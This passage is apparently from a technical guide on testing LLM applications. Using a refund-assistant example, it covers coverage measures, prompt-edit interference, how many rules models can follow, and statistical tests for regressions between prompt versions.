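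The argument for testing only small combinations comes from records of real failures. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system that collects and stores scientific data, and counted how many conditions had to hold for each failure to appear. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) reports that, for the same system, a single condition was enough for 67% of the failures, two or fewer for 93%, and three or fewer for 98%.

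The 2004 paper also reviews earlier studies. In 109 medical-device recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing all pairs of conditions could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six. In the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, pairwise testing found over 80% of the planning bugs in two classes but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) put the share of faults that pairwise testing could identify at 50% to 97% across various studies.

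NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule and recommends covering all four-way to six-way combinations for very strong assurance, while warning that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect. Kuhn and colleagues cite a tool that covers all pairs of values for 20 ten-value inputs in 180 tests, but estimate that covering all four-way combinations may take 20,000. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, which summarises six studies, describes the data on this pattern as "certainly not conclusive". Error reports also include only failures that somebody noticed, so a fault that needs eight unusual conditions may never have been recorded.

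None of these data establish how many conditions must combine to make a language model fail. In ordinary code, a fault often takes effect only when a few nested conditions are met. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei give the example of a faulty statement that runs only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300, and no other factor affects whether it runs. An LLM computes each token from all the text before it, so a tester can't assume that any factor is irrelevant.

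The 2004 paper also limits its argument to software that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events and whose variables have a small set of distinct values. A conversation with a customer meets neither condition. When a variable has many values, testers normally group those they expect the software to treat alike into equivalence classes and test one value from each. This is reasonable for the limit check, where $150 and $160 will get the same result. It is much less safe to assume that an LLM will treat two angry messages about the same broken kettle alike. A covering array also counts a combination as tested after one appearance, but an LLM that fails on that combination one time in 20 will usually pass a single test.

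Researchers have started to adapt the method. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues apply it to LLMs in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, and NIST (2024) has a project with Virginia Tech on combinatorial coverage for AI-enabled systems. Even without the interaction rule, a covering array is a sensible way to spread a limited number of tests. It suits the pipeline's decide stage better than a whole conversation, because that stage receives the request type, order age and amount as separate fields.

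### Paths through a pipeline

A tester can also count the paths through a pipeline. With five request types, each request can end in one of four ways: the decide stage approves an amount within the limit, it approves an amount over the limit and the code escalates the request, it refuses the request, or the decide stage itself escalates the request. This makes 20 paths, though the shop's policy may rule some of them out.

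Five of these paths are hard to reach from outside the pipeline. The decide stage has its own rule about refunds above $200, so the limit check only matters when the model breaks that rule. End-to-end tests might never cause the model to break it, and the team could ship a limit check that doesn't work. The tester can avoid this by sending "approve, $250" directly to the check. A team that runs the same check on the output of a single prompt can test it this way too.

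Path coverage doesn't replace rule coverage. Several of the decide stage's 14 rules may lead to a refusal, so a single test of the refusal path would exercise only one or two of them. Counting paths also depends on the developer fixing the order of the stages. A single-prompt agent's tool calls also form paths, but the model chooses which tools to call and how often, so the tester can't list every path in advance.

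### Prompt Coverage Adequacy

All these counts require someone to know which test belongs to which rule. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, propose a way to match them automatically. They designed it for a different situation, in which an LLM writes a program from a prompt and the tests check the program.

One of their examples is a function that should average the whole numbers from *n* to *m*, round the result and convert it to binary, or return −1 if *n* is greater than *m*. Suppose the LLM's program leaves out the check for *n* greater than *m*. Two tests with *n* no greater than *m* would run every line, giving 100% statement coverage. A third test, with *n* = 7 and *m* = 5, would expose the fault but wouldn't raise coverage, because the code that should handle this case is missing.

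Prompt coverage instead compares the tests with the prompt. It relies on cross-entropy, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a test *T* made up of tokens *t₁* to *tₙ*, and a set of requirements *R*, the formula is:

*H*(*T* | *R*) = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *P*(*tᵢ* | *t₁* … *tᵢ₋₁*, *R*)

A test that fits the requirements should get a low value. To find out which requirement it fits, the method uses spotlighting, a technique that makes the model pay more attention to a chosen passage. If the passage's share of attention, *ψ*, is below a target *ψ\**, spotlighting adds log(*ψ\**/*ψ*) to the attention scores of its tokens. Tambon and colleagues set the target at 0.1. A test covers requirement *Rᵢ* if spotlighting that requirement makes the test sufficiently less surprising:

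*H*(*T* | *R* with *Rᵢ* spotlighted) − *H*(*T* | *R*) < *τ*

The threshold *τ* is zero or slightly negative, and the researchers tuned it on a few examples because spotlighting adds some noise of its own. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Split the prompt into separate requirements.
2. Measure how surprising a test is, given the full prompt.
3. Spotlight each requirement that no earlier test has covered, and measure again.
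4. Mark a requirement as covered if the surprise falls past the threshold.
5. After the last test, divide the number of covered requirements by the total.

The average surprise per token becomes unreliable for long tests, so the tool instead asks the model whether the test follows from the requirements and measures surprise only at the token that means yes.

To see whether the measure helps, Tambon and colleagues collected faulty programs that the existing tests had failed to catch, covering 88 tasks from HumanEval+ and 68 from LiveCodeBench, two sets of Python programming problems. GPT-4.1-nano then wrote more tests, guided either by the requirements that prompt coverage had marked as uncovered or by the lines of code that hadn't run. A fault counted as found if a new test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

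| | Guided by prompt coverage | Guided by code coverage |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 43 of 88 (49%) | 16 of 88 (18%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 39 of 68 (57%) | 16 of 68 (24%) |

Code coverage still found nine faults that prompt coverage missed, so a team testing generated code has reason to use both.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the new measure. The test-writing model received the prompt with its coverage gaps marked in one condition and the faulty program, which is a poor guide to the right answer, in the other. No condition gave it the unmarked prompt, so part of the gain may come simply from seeing the requirements. Wrong expected answers also kept the tests from detecting some faults. On HumanEval+, the tests guided by prompt coverage made 81 of the 88 faulty programs behave differently from a correct one, but only 43 of those differences counted as detections.

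In a separate analysis, suites with higher prompt coverage found more faults than suites with the same number of tests but lower coverage. For suites of three tests, going from no coverage to full coverage raised the chance of detecting a fault by 15 or 39 percentage points on HumanEval+, depending on the model that measured the coverage, and by 7 or 9 points on LiveCodeBench. The benefit shrank as the suites grew.

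Applying the measure to a system prompt is an extrapolation from short programming prompts that each had only a few requirements. For the refund assistant, a test would be a customer's message with the expected behaviour, and spotlighting the 30-day rule should make a test about a late return less surprising. This might work, but a prompt with 40 overlapping rules could produce a much weaker signal. The results were already weaker on LiveCodeBench, whose tasks often embed the requirements in a story. The method also needs access to a model's attention, which commercial providers don't offer, although a team could measure coverage with an open model and run the assistant on another. Because the method checks one requirement at a time, it doesn't measure whether the tests cover pairs of requirements.

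### What developers test

Most published test suites concentrate on the code around the model. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications built with them, which together contained about 127,000 distinct test functions. The researchers sampled test functions from each group and classified by hand what each one tested.

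| What the test targets | Frameworks (377 tests) | Applications (382 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 1% | About 1% |
| The model | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Tools, parsers, databases and similar resources | 29.7% | 39.2% |

The remaining tests covered workflows, logging, configuration and other parts. Hasan and colleagues consider the pattern partly rational, since developers put their effort into what they can control and verify. But many teams specify behaviour in prompts. *Characterizing Agents in Production*, which draws on 20 case studies and a survey of 306 practitioners, reports that 70% of production agents rely on prompting off-the-shelf models instead of retraining them.

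The 1% figure represents only about four tests per group. The study also looked only at Python functions in files whose names begin with "test_", so it would miss evaluations kept as data files or run on a separate platform. A test that targets a workflow may also run a prompt, unless it replaces the model with a fixed response.

A broader search, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026), found more testing. It covered 157 open-source agent projects, including their evaluation scripts and benchmarks. Conventional tests were present in 137 projects (87%), and evaluations, benchmarks or adversarial tests in 78 (50%). Gemini CLI, for example, has evaluations that check whether the agent chooses the expected sequence of tools. Only eight projects (5%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks, which use text in a web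 page or file to redirect the agent. These figures count projects, so one with a single evaluation script counts as much as one with hundreds. They also exclude any tests or evaluations that teams keep private.

Neither study measured how many of a prompt's rules the tests cover. Test coverage of the code around the model also has gaps. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, studied ten widely used agents, including OpenHands and OpenClaw. On average, the projects' own tests ran 44% of the lines and 41% of the branches in code that depends on the model's output, such as code that looks up the tool the model names and reads the arguments it supplies.

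Xiong and colleagues also used mutation testing to measure how well the tests detect faults. In this method, a tool makes small deliberate errors in a program, and the mutation score is the share of these errors that cause at least one test to fail. The average score was 34%.

This affects the choice of design because a pipeline needs such code at every interface. Ordinary coverage tools can measure it, which is an advantage over a prompt, but only if somebody writes the tests. Line coverage of this code averaged 39% in the study's five multi-agent systems (ranging from 5% to 68%) and 49% in its five single-agent systems (27% to 93%). Because coverage varied so much within each group, the difference is weak evidence that more elaborate designs get less thorough tests.

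Good tests for this code are hard to write because they have to imitate the data and program state that the surrounding parts would supply. Xiong and colleagues built a generator, HarnessTester, that works out what data and state a test needs before writing it. It found 122 bugs in the agents' latest versions, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. Its tests also caught 43 of 250 past bugs in these projects, while the best general-purpose generator caught two.

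## Working out what a change can affect

Suppose the shop extends the return period for unwanted goods from 30 days to 45. The team edits one rule and could then rerun several hundred tests. Each test costs money and has to run several times because the output varies, so the team would like to run only the tests whose results the edit could change.

### Choosing tests in ordinary software

Engineers use change-impact analysis to work out which parts of a program a change could affect, and regression-test selection to choose which existing tests to rerun. Both rely on dependencies between pieces of code. One piece depends on another if it calls the other or uses data the other produces.

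The code around the refund assistant might include one function that counts the days since delivery, one that converts currencies, and one that calls the currency converter and then checks the $200 limit. A test selection tool records which functions each test runs. After an edit, it compares the old and new code to find the changed functions, then selects every test that ran one of them. If an engineer edits the currency converter, the tool selects the tests for currency conversion and the limit, and skips those for counting days.

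Skipping tests that run only unchanged code is reasonable because that code gives the same result on the same input. Researchers call a selection method safe if it never skips a test that the change could cause to fail. This guarantee holds only if the tool tracks every dependency, including configuration files and databases, and the program behaves the same way each time it runs.

### Why a shared prompt has no useful dependency graph

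With a single prompt, the model reads all 40 rules on every call, so every test depends on the edited rule and a test selection tool would pick the whole suite. Changing "30" to "45" in that rule alters the model's scores for possible next tokens at least slightly, even when the customer is asking about a broken kettle. Most of these effects are too small to change a reply, but a dependency graph can't show which ones are large enough to do so.

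Sculley and colleagues at Google described an earlier version of this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), calling it "changing anything changes everything". In their example, a model makes predictions from several input signals. If one signal starts to behave differently, retraining can change the weight the model gives to all the others. Adding or removing a signal, or changing the training settings, can have the same effect. One remedy they discussed was to train separate models and combine their outputs. They warned that improving one of those models could make the combination worse if its remaining errors coincided more often with the errors of the others.

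The signals in their example become entangled during training, whereas the rules in a prompt interact each time the model reads them. Editing a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the effects of an edit are at least quicker to measure than if the model had to be retrained.

### Measuring interference between modules

Lin and Liu measured how far an edit spreads in their June 2026 paper, *Instruction Bleed*. They define a paired shift as the average change in one module's score after someone edits a different module:

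*Δ* = average over inputs *x* of [*s*(*x*, edited prompt) − *s*(*x*, original prompt)]

The shift is paired because each input gets a score under both prompts, so differences between easy and hard inputs cancel out. An edit counts as interference if nobody intended it to affect the score and the 95% confidence interval for the shift excludes zero.

One experiment tested career-ops, an open-source agent that assesses job advertisements for a candidate, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model. The experiment tracked a 1-to-5 score for how well the candidate's background fits the job, and ran 12 job descriptions three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 144 trials.

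| Condition | Mean score | Shift | Effect size (*d*) | 95% interval for the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2.72 | – | – | – |
| Add an unrelated 200-line module for assessing recipes | 2.69 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.19 to +0.11 |
| Add one irrelevant category to a table in the shared rules | 2.89 | +0.17 | 0.63 | +0.03 to +0.31 |
| Change headings, symbols and section order in other modules | 2.64 | −0.08 | −0.29 | −0.25 to +0.08 |

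Only the irrelevant category produced a detectable shift. It raised the score for eight of the 12 jobs, but the agent's final recommendation did not change under any condition.

The shift of 0.17 is small compared with the spread of the scores, which had a standard deviation of 1.23. The effect size of 0.63 is a Cohen's *d* that divides the average shift by how much the shift varied from job to job, so it measures how consistent the shift was. The lower end of the shift's interval is close to zero, and 12 jobs are too few to settle whether the effect is real. They are also too few to settle the two null results. Both intervals include −0.17, so the recipe module or the formatting changes could have had an effect of the same size in the other direction.

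A more serious problem is that the edited part of the prompt was related to the score being measured. Lin and Liu chose the fit score because it was the one most directly downstream of the table they edited, and an engineer drawing a dependency graph by hand would probably have connected the two. The recipe module, which was unrelated, had no detectable effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence that irrelevant content can interfere with a related task than that an edit can affect any behaviour, however unrelated.

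Lin and Liu argue that small shifts matter even when no decision changes, because other software may rank jobs by their scores and because ordinary tests check only decisions. A similar shift might make the refund assistant approve a borderline request in eight runs out of ten instead of seven. Lin and Liu present the study as a proof of concept on one model and one system. They also predict that interference will be stronger between modules with related content and will vary between models. If related modules do interfere more, a tester with little time should start with the rules closest in meaning to the edited one.

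Some evidence from Claude Code's prompt suggests that changing one block can affect behaviours specified in others. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) removed 22 of the prompt's blocks one at a time, each time running 22 tests, one for each block, on Claude Haiku 4.5. Every removal lowered the average score, by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The removed block's own test could account for a drop of at most 1/22, or about 0.045, so scores on other tests must also have fallen when the drop was larger. Mason also rewrote three commands in a Spanish translation as plain statements. Before the rewrite, removing pairs of blocks tended to improve results on the tests for three other blocks, which were not edited. After the rewrite, it made those results worse. However, each test ran only three times, and an unusually good run of the original prompt would make every removal look harmful.

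### Improvements that make another task worse

A team may also add general advice to a prompt and expect it to help everywhere. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* tests this with two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model did three kinds of task: extracting data as strict JSON, answering questions from supplied documents, with citations, and following instructions about format or refusal. The baseline was a minimal prompt for each task. The other conditions added a short instruction-following text, a list of generic rules, a full "improved" system prompt, or general guidance that explicitly preserved the task's own requirements.

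| Cases passed out of 30 | Baseline | Short text | Generic rules | Full prompt | Guidance preserving requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama, cited answers | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen, cited answers | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

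The generic rules made Qwen pass 18 more extraction cases but fail 17 more of the questions that needed cited answers. Its total across the three tasks fell only from 50 to 48 out of 90, so a team that looked only at the total would have missed both effects, and a team that tested only extraction would have seen only the improvement.

Some of the smaller differences could be chance. Llama's fall from 19 to 16 on cited answers is well within the margin of error, and each case ran only once. The extraction results mostly reflect a weak baseline, which often wrapped the JSON in extra text. The checks for cited answers tested for citation marks and expected words, not whether the citations supported the answers. But Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 is unlikely to be chance, and Llama did slightly better on the same task with the same rules. A team therefore can't assume that an edit tested on one model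 will be harmless on another.

### How many rules a model can follow

Adding a rule also makes the list longer, which can affect every other rule. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a benchmark called IFScale, which asks for a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words and counts each word as one instruction. Of the 20 models tested, from seven providers, even the best followed only 68% of the instructions when given 500. As instructions were added, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed almost perfect up to a certain point and then declined quickly, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout lost accuracy fastest at the start.

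Newer models do much better on this test. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*, a 2026 report from Arize, which sells evaluation tools, found that they could include all 500 words, so Arize extended the test to thousands. GPT-5.5 was still 99% accurate at 5,000 words, while Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well up to 5,000, then sometimes used its whole output budget on reasoning and wrote little or no report. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750. Including a given word is an easy rule with no conditions, so these results don't show that a model can follow 5,000 refund rules.

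Rules also differ in difficulty, which makes it hard to express a model's limit as a number of rules. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, tried to avoid this problem by making all the rules alike. GPT-4o mini had to copy out texts of random words while replacing certain words with others, and a program checked 642,430 replacements from 2,958 requests. Kutomanov then fitted a statistical model in which each new rule adds two penalties, one for lengthening the list and one for its own position in it. The capacity is the number of rules at which these penalties add up to the gap between GPT-4o mini's starting level and 95% accuracy. It was 37 or 38 rules for short texts with few replacements, and 18 or 19 when GPT-4o mini had to replace every word. This capacity is a calculated index, not the list length at which Kutomanov saw accuracy fall to 95%.

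Kutomanov's November follow-up, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), tested seven models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, two versions of Gemini Flash Lite and three of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. It lowered the threshold from 95% to 50% because the 95% figures depended too heavily on how the calculation treated variation between requests. At the new threshold, capacities ranged from 10 rules for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 36 for GPT-4o mini. The October method had given GPT-4o mini a capacity of 44 to 46 rules at the same threshold, so the estimate depends a good deal on the statistical model.

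The follow-up also counted misfires, in which the model changes a word that no rule mentions. An outside analyst, Dipankar Sarkar, had noticed them in a subset of the October data. In 66% of the answers with misfires, the model made all the required replacements correctly. Misfires are another reason to test near misses, such as a damaged item returned on day 50 after the change to 45 days.

### Following all the rules at once

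A small failure rate matters more when every rule has to hold. If a model follows each of 40 rules 98% of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that it follows all of them is:

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

To follow all 40 rules in 95% of replies, a model would have to follow each one about 99.87% of the time. These figures hold only if every rule applies to every reply. If a refund conversation involves only ten rules and the model follows each one 98% of the time, the chance of following all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

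*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) measured the same thing with essays that had to satisfy 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present, such as a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or prohibited particular words. Five models each wrote 160 essays at each number of rules. At 40 rules, the models followed every rule in 9% to 31% of essays, well below 45%. At 80 rules, no model followed every rule in more than 2% of essays.

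These results can also test the assumption that a rule's success rate stays the same as the list grows. If it did, a model that followed all ten rules with probability *p* would follow all 40 with probability *p*⁴.

| Model | All 10 rules followed | Prediction for 40 rules | All 40 rules followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 77% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 71% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 52% | 12% |
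| Qwen 35B | 73% | 28% | 10% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 12% | 9% |

Every model did worse than predicted, though Qwen 27B only slightly. The models should have done better than predicted, because the 30 extra rules were easier on average than the first ten. One possible reason they did worse is that they had to fit more and more required words into an essay of limited length.

Multiplying the success rates of individual instructions predicts fairly well how often a model will follow all of them, if those rates are measured with all the instructions present. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Instructions Multiply* using ManyIFEval, a benchmark that combines 216 writing tasks with one to ten instructions. They evaluated ten models, namely GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. For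 six of them, they predicted how often the model would follow all ten instructions. Multiplying success rates measured one instruction at a time missed the true figure by 34 percentage points on average, while multiplying rates measured with all ten present missed by only two. The longer list mainly changed the success rate of each instruction, and failures remained close to independent.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, reached a similar conclusion with 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Failures on different rules had an average correlation of only 0.067. The strongest correlations were between rules that depended on the same feature of the output, such as the number of sentences. Each added rule reduced the average success rate to 92.2% of its previous level, and GPT-5.5 followed all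 the rules less than half the time once there were seven. The average decline is much too steep to apply to a typical refund rule, because Vasileva's rules included tasks such as writing palindromic sentences.

A better formula therefore lets each success rate depend on the whole list of *n* rules:

*P*(all followed) = *p₁*(*n*) × *p₂*(*n*) × … × *pₙ*(*n*)

An added rule can therefore do damage that no single test would reveal. Suppose the refund assistant gets a 41st rule, and every rule's success rate falls from 98% to 97.5%. Few teams run enough tests to detect a drop of half a percentage point on one rule. But if all 41 rules apply, the chance of following them all is about 35%, compared with 44% if the rates had stayed at 98%.

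The drop in compliance can also occur mostly in one rule. In a separate coding benchmark, Harada and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro kept lines of code under the maximum length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but only 20% of the time when five other rules were present. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 97% to 2%.

Layout changes also need testing, despite Lin and Liu's null result. At 40 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash's compliance rate was 18 percentage points lower when Eliav's rules were written as continuous prose than when they were a plain list, while the other models' rates hardly changed. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's compliance rate by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini's by 8.7.

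### What separate calls isolate

In the pipeline, the 45-day rule belongs to the decide stage, so earlier test results for the classify and retrieve stages remain valid. The decide stage has 14 rules with five tests each, so the team has to rerun 70 tests for that stage instead of the 200 for the single prompt.

The reply stage's prompt hasn't changed, but the edit has changed its input. The stage may now receive approvals for 40-day-old orders with a reason that mentions the new policy, and earlier tests may not have included such a case.

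An edit further upstream can make a later stage perform worse without changing its behaviour on any particular input. Suppose the decide stage is right about 99% of requests labelled "damaged" and 90% of those labelled "changed mind". If 30% of requests carry the second label, the stage is right 96.3% of the time. If an edit to the classify stage raises that share to 50%, the figure falls to 94.5%:

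0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.945

The tester can limit the extra work by replaying saved messages several times through the old and new versions of the classify stage. Where the labels match, the later stages receive the same inputs as before and don't need another run. This works well after the classify stage, which has only five possible labels, but saves little after the decide stage, whose free-text reason will be worded differently almost every time.

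Isolation also depends on what the stages share. If two stages include the same text module, such as a company-wide policy on tone, an edit to that module changes both. A dependency graph does help here, because the build program tracks which prompts include which modules. Shared memory also links stages, since a stage that writes a customer note can affect any stage that later reads it.

The success rates for individual rules still multiply when the rules are split across separate calls. If all 40 rules still apply and the model follows each one 98% of the time, the chance of following them all remains 45%, however the team divides them. A pipeline improves on this only if shorter lists make the model more reliable. If the success rate for each rule rose to 99%, the chance of following them all would be 67%, before counting any new errors at the interfaces between calls.

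### What to rerun

Testers should rerun the full suite after any edit to a single prompt, including a change of layout. For a pipeline, they should rerun all the tests for each stage whose prompt changed, then test later stages on any new inputs, then run the end-to-end tests.

| Change | Single prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Edit, add, move or reformat a rule | Full suite | All tests for that stage, later stages on changed inputs, end-to-end tests |
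| Edit a shared text module | Full suite for every prompt that includes it | The same steps for every stage that includes it |
| Change an interface's format | Tests of any code that reads the output, then the full suite if the prompt changed | Tests for the stages on both sides, later stages on changed inputs, end-to-end tests |
| Change the model or its settings | Full suite | All tests for every stage that uses the model, then end-to-end tests |
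| Edit ordinary code | Tests that run the changed code, plus the full suite if it alters what the model receives | Tests that run the changed code, later stages on changed inputs, end-to-end tests |

Running the full suite after every small edit may cost too much. A team with a single prompt can first run the tests for the edited rule, its near misses, and rules on the same topic or the same feature of the reply. It can add a random sample of the remaining tests and run the full suite just before release. The sample is meant to catch unexpected effects, such as when Qwen stopped giving properly cited answers. Unlike test selection in ordinary software, this shortcut can't guarantee that the edit doesn't affect the skipped tests.

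## Deciding whether a change made behaviour worse

The shop has extended its return period to 45 days, and the team has updated the prompt and rerun its tests. Some cases that passed with the old prompt now fail, and some that failed now pass. A few of these changes would have appeared without the edit, because the output varies from run to run. The team has to decide whether the rest show that the new prompt made behaviour worse overall.

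### Setting up a fair comparison

A careful comparison takes six steps:

1. Freeze the test cases, the model version and everything else that the edit isn't meant to change.
2. Decide in advance how much loss is tolerable.
3. Run the old and new versions on the same cases, more than once if the budget allows.
4. Compare the two versions case by case.
5. Check groups of related cases as well as the total.
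6. Release the new version gradually.

The tester has to fix the current date along with the order record, because an order that is 44 days old today will be 46 days old in two days. The team should also rerun the old version instead of reusing last month's results, since the provider may have changed something in the meantime. Cases whose right answer has changed should be left out of the comparison. For example, the return policy changed, so the old prompt is right to refuse a return on day 40 and the new one is right to accept it.

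The judging model has to stay the same too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that when three judging models moved to new versions, 37% to 59% of the places in a judge's top 30% went to different answers, although the set of answers being judged was the same. Rerunning the same version also changed some verdicts, but the share was 12 to 35 percentage points lower.

Repeated runs measure how often each case passes, but they don't replace additional cases. Running one message about a kettle ten times tells the team little about how the assistant handles other messages. If the team can do 1,000 runs per version, running 500 cases twice gives a more precise overall pass rate than running 100 cases ten times. Repeats are most useful when labelling cases takes a lot of time or money, or when the team needs an accurate rate for one critical case.

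A team can save runs by stopping once the evidence is clear. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses a sequential test, which checks after each run whether the results so far favour "worse" or "not worse" strongly enough to stop. In experiments with five models and three scenarios, this cut the number of runs by 78%. The test has to be designed for repeated checking, because a team that applies an ordinary test after every batch and stops at the first significant result will get many more false alarms than it expects.

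### Counting the cases that changed

Suppose each version runs once on 500 cases, with these invented results:

| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt passes** | 455 | 20 |
| **Old prompt fails** | 8 | 17 |

The old prompt passes 475 cases (95%) and the new one 463 (92.6%). McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 28 cases on which the two versions disagree. The other 472 came out the same both times, so they provide no evidence about which prompt is better. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 28 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of 20 or more going from pass to fail would be:

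*P*(*X* ≥ 20) = Σₖ₌₂₀²⁸ C(28, *k*) / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.018

This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the team should conclude that the new prompt is worse. If the team had ignored the pairing and treated 95% and 92.6% as results from two different sets of cases, the figure would have been about 0.058, and they would have missed the regression. Pairing cancels out the differences between easy and hard cases, as in Lin and Liu's experiment.

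In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend this one-sided form of the test, which checks only for losses. They used it on changes that make a model cheaper to run, such as storing its numbers less precisely. Rerunning Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions at temperature zero changed 1.3% of the results. Moving it to different hardware or serving software changed 2.4% to 2.8%. None of these reruns showed a significant loss.

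The number of changed results is therefore a poor measure of harm. In the same experiments, one less precise version of the model changed 8.7% of results without losing accuracy. Another changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, which the test easily detected.

### Deciding how much loss to accept

A new version may still be worse even if a test finds no significant loss. Suppose a team runs 100 cases, and two go from pass to fail while two go from fail to pass. The pass rate is unchanged, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −3.9 to +3.9 percentage points, so the new prompt could be almost four points worse.

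A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. The team chooses a margin *Δ*, the largest loss it would tolerate, before seeing any results. As *Multiple testing* (2026) sets out the method, the test starts from the assumption that the loss is at least *Δ* and looks for evidence against it:

assumption to reject: new − old ≤ −*Δ*

conclusion if rejected: new − old > −*Δ*

The team accepts the new version if the lower end of the confidence interval is above −*Δ*. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) derives this rule for comparing predictive models. With a margin of two points, the 100-case test above isn't enough to accept the edit. If the team ran 500 cases and ten changed in each direction, the interval would be −1.8 to +1.8, and the team could accept the edit. The 500 cases in the table give an interval of −4.5 to −0.3, so that edit fails.

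*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also uses a margin of two points, but bases it on what 2,000 test items could measure, not on the consequences of a mistake. It recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action has serious consequences. The shop would do better to start from those consequences, and might accept a two-point drop in friendly wording but only a half-point rise in wrongful refusals. If the result changes between versions in 4% of cases, the team needs over 6,000 cases to get an interval narrow enough for the half-point margin, even when the new prompt is exactly as good as the old one.

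Small losses can also build up over several releases. Four edits that each lower the score by 1.5 points would all pass a two-point margin, but together they would lower it by six. The team can guard against this by comparing each new version with a fixed older one as well as with the current one.

Requiring a clear improvement before accepting an edit is stricter still. *TAME* (2026) tested this with an automated system that repeatedly revised its own prompt, starting from a strong prompt and judging each edit on few cases. When the system accepted any apparent gain, 45% of the accepted edits were not real improvements, and in seven of ten runs it deployed a prompt that scored more than 0.02 below an earlier one. No run had a drop that large when the system required a gain of at least one standard error, or at least two. However, with the two-standard-error rule, final scores were 0.02 lower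 and two of the ten runs accepted no edits.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose an edit lowers the classify stage's test pass rate from 98% to 95%. The rest of the pipeline passes 92% of its tests, independently of the classify stage, and a customer gets the right result only if both parts succeed. The pass rate for the whole pipeline then falls from 0.98 × 0.92 = 90.2% to 0.95 × 0.92 = 87.4%.

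To detect a fall from *p₁* to *p₂*, the number of cases needed for each version is:

*n* = (*z₁* + *z₂*)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

Here *z₁* is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5% significance, so the test would raise a false alarm 5% of the time if nothing had changed. For 80% power, *z₂* is 0.84, so the team would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five.

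| | Classify stage | Whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate before | 98% | 90.2% |
| Pass rate after | 95% | 87.4% |
| *p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*) | 0.0671 | 0.1988 |
| (*p₁* − *p₂*)² | 0.00090 | 0.00076 |
| Cases per version | about 585 | about 2,050 |

The end-to-end test needs 3.5 times as many cases, mainly because failures elsewhere in the pipeline add variation unrelated to the edit. Each end-to-end run also takes four model calls, so testing both versions takes about 16,400 calls end to end, compared with 1,170 for the classify stage alone. A single-prompt assistant has no classify stage to test separately, so testers would have to detect a similar mistake in reading the message from its final results.

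These numbers hold only if the cases are independent and resemble real requests, and the oracle makes no mistakes. If later stages sometimes make up for a wrong label, the end-to-end fall will be smaller than 2.8 points and even harder to detect.

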